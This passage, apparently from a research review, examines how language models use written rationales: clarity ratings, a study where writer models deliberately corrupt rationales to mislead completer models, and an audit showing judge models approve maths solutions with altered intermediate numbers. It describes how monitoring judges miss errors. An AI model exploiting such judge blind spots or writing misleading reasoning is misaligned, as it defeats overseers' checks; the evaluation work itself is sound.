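Pal and colleagues also built rationales one sentence at a time. Two models each generated three candidates of up to 15 tokens, and the researchers added the one with the lowest perplexity under a third model, meaning the one that model predicted best. They repeated this until the rationale was complete.

Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare then rated rationales from four sources. The table gives each source's average rating for clarity of steps, relative to the lowest-rated source, and the five models' average accuracy when given each source's rationales with the answers deleted.

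| Source of rationales | Clarity rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 39% |
| QwQ and GPT-OSS propose, DAPO chooses | +0.31 | 38% |
| DAPO-32B | +1.16 | 38% |
| QwQ and DAPO propose, GPT-OSS chooses | +1.58 | 40% |

The ratings differed a lot across these four sources while the accuracies hardly differed, so completer success would have been almost useless as a guide to how clear people found the text. Pal and colleagues report that agreement between models predicted the ratings better than accuracy did.

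I wouldn't put much weight on that correlation, because it rests on only four sources. Each comparison between two sources used 375 pairs of ratings, so the differences between these four are fairly reliable, but they are little evidence about a fifth. The participants also only rated the rationales and didn't have to use them for anything, such as finding a mistake. A confident text that points firmly to one conclusion could raise both agreement and ratings whether or not the conclusion is right.

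In the least-surprising method, the chooser picks text that it finds predictable. A sentence can be predictable because its phrasing is familiar or because it follows naturally from the sentence before, so the method does not test for familiar wording alone. The candidates also come from different models and can differ in content, so the chooser may be picking a better step. The penalty that Cetin and colleagues used for their teacher has the same ambiguity.

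GPT-OSS-20B scored 41% with the rationales it had helped to select and 45% with none, so there is no sign in its accuracy that the text particularly suited it. Pairs of models did agree more when one of them had written the rationale. This could be because the wording was familiar to that model or, more simply, because a model tends to repeat its own conclusion. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers could write each step in several ways with the same content, then compare completers' success with the least and most surprising versions.

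### Correct and corrupted rationales

Besides the rationales with planted errors, Aggarwal and colleagues gave completers normal ones, in all 28 combinations of four writers and seven completers. The completers didn't know which model had written the text. The study reports three measures:

- **Verifiability** is how often the completer reaches the writer's intended answer.
- **Correctability** is the share of the completer's own wrong answers that a normal rationale corrects.
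- **Deceptiveness** is the share of the completer's own right answers that a corrupted rationale overturns.

| Benchmark | Verifiability | Correctability | Deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 96.6% | 73.2% | 49.2% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 96.0% | 73.4% | 40.4% |
| ARC (science) | 81.9% | 64.0% | 27.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% | 74.0% | 29.9% |

Aggarwal and colleagues had another model write 250 new questions in the style of each benchmark. Every average stayed within about 7 points of the original, so memorized questions don't explain the results.

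How much a rationale helped depended mostly on the completer, but how much it harmed depended mostly on the writer. On GSM8K, deceptiveness varied by 66 points across the four writers and by 35 points across the seven completers. The writers differed partly in how often they followed the instruction to corrupt their rationales. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest deceptiveness on every benchmark because it often returned a correct rationale instead. A fairer comparison of the texts would exclude the supposedly corrupted rationales that contain no error.

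Larger completers weren't reliably harder to mislead. Phi4-14B resisted best on all four benchmarks, ahead of Llama3.1-70B, which is five times its size.

### How much of the agreement could be copying

Despite the term "verifiability", the completer didn't have to check anything. The writers had to end their normal rationales with an answer line, and the completers received the text unchanged. Nearly all of the 96.6% on GSM8K could therefore be copying.

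Garcia, who found that small models usually follow a wrong answer line after correct steps, also tested the reverse on the same benchmark. When the steps contained errors but the answer line was right, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right answer 95% of the time and Qwen3-8B did so 98.7% of the time. A score of 96.6% is about what these models would get from a correct answer line after flawed steps.

Completers don't always copy the writer's answer, though. Mistral-7B matched it 97% of the time on GSM8K but only 33% on CommonsenseQA. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that completers can already answer many science and commonsense questions without the rationale, so they can give their own answer instead of the writer's.

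Correctability is also lower than we would expect if the completers were copying answers. Falcon3-10B matched the writers' answers on 97% of GSM8K questions but corrected only 49% of its own errors. If it got half the questions wrong alone, it would still get about 25% of all questions wrong after reading the rationale. Since at most 3% of its answers could differ from the writers', the writers would have to be wrong on at least 22% of the questions, which is hard to believe of models like DeepSeek-R1 on school arithmetic. The two measures probably used different text or scoring, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the completers copied.

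Correctability also depends on how accurate the completers were without a rationale. Most of them got most GSM8K questions wrong on their own, though a model like Llama3.1-70B normally scores far higher when it can write out its working. They probably had to answer immediately. If so, some of the 73.2% comes from having any worked solution, even one the completer could have written itself.

### Following a text without checking it

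Deceptiveness is the more informative result for clarity because it shows that completers follow a text without checking it properly. Models asked to check reasoning can also miss errors. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) audited a metric that counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judge model approves its reasoning. They took 720 correct maths solutions, made four damaged copies of each and asked three judges to assess them all. The table shows how often each judge approved.

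| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The fourth damaged version omitted the last quarter of the reasoning but still included the answer. This deletion lowered approval by only 3 to 8 points.

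Changing a number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to any judge. The two larger judges, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, rejected most solutions in which only the final answer was wrong. But they approved more solutions when the same wrong number appeared throughout, although that version contains more errors. Their verdicts seem to have depended mainly on whether the reasoning agreed with the answer.

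The middle-number result may exaggerate the problem. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether later steps used each changed number, so some of the edits may have been harmless. Still, if judges asked to assess the reasoning miss errors like these, a completer that only has to produce an answer is unlikely to check reasoning reliably. The judges' misses also make it harder to interpret the success of Roytburg and colleagues' weak monitors on planted errors, because those rationales all ended in wrong answers that a monitor could notice without finding the faulty step.

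### A paired test

Both kinds of edit can be combined in one test, with the same completer and the same question. For the polynomial problem, the prefix would give the factored form of p(x) and then end in one of three ways:

- **Original:** p(0) = 6r and p(4) = 24 − 6r, so the answer is 24.
- **Answer-free:** p(0) = 6r and p(4) = 24 − 6r.
- **Wrong step:** p(0) = 6r and p(4) = 30 − 6r.

The last version leads to 30. The completer would continue many times from each version, and many times with no rationale. Researchers would record how often it reaches 24 and, for the wrong-step version, how often it reaches 30. They need the second count to tell whether the completer followed the mistake or gave other wrong answers because of it.

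The version of the rationale with a wrong step shouldn't state an answer, because the answer can hide how the completer treats the steps. When Garcia corrupted the last third of GSM8K solutions, including the answer line, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

The table shows four possible patterns, with invented percentages.

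| No rationale: 24 | Original: 24 | Answer-free: 24 | Wrong step: 24 | Wrong step: 30 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 98% | 38% | 36% | 5% | The completer copied the answer and made little use of the working |
| 36% | 98% | 90% | 8% | 85% | It used the working without checking it |
| 36% | 98% | 90% | 80% | 12% | It used the working and usually corrected the mistake |
| 90% | 98% | 91% | 90% | 3% | It could already solve the problem |

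An ordinary completer score can't distinguish these patterns, since the original prefix scores 98% in all of them. Deleting the answer separates the first pattern from the other two. The second and third differ only in their scores on the wrong-step version, and the third is the best evidence that the completer could check the text. But the completer may have redone the last step without noticing the mistake, since completers often recover from errors in a prefix.

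Reading the continuations helps settle this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts them into three kinds: the model continues correctly without mentioning the error, explicitly corrects it, or follows it. Only an explicit correction is clear evidence of checking. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a variant that hides the question, so a model can't succeed by ignoring the rationale and starting again. This would work for the polynomial problem only if the prefix also specified what to calculate.

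*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used GPT-5 to remove the formal answer and comments about the conclusion, so that the remaining text implied the answer without stating it. GPT-5 then wrote incorrect versions by making small changes, such as adding a negation or swapping a word, while keeping the original style and length. A simple program can change a number more predictably, but someone has to confirm that the later reasoning depends on that number and work out which wrong answer should follow.

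Replacing an answer with filler text can cause errors. Garcia replaced some answer lines with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." and Phi-3-mini then put the wrong sign on 58 of 100 answers. Deleting the answer line is safer. For inserted errors, a harmless edit of about the same size would show how much editing alone disturbs the completer.

To compare two writers, researchers could plant the same mistake in each one's rationale for the same problem. If completer models from several families correct it more often in one writer's text, that text is probably easier to check, at least for models. People could also try to find the mistake and rate how clear the text is.
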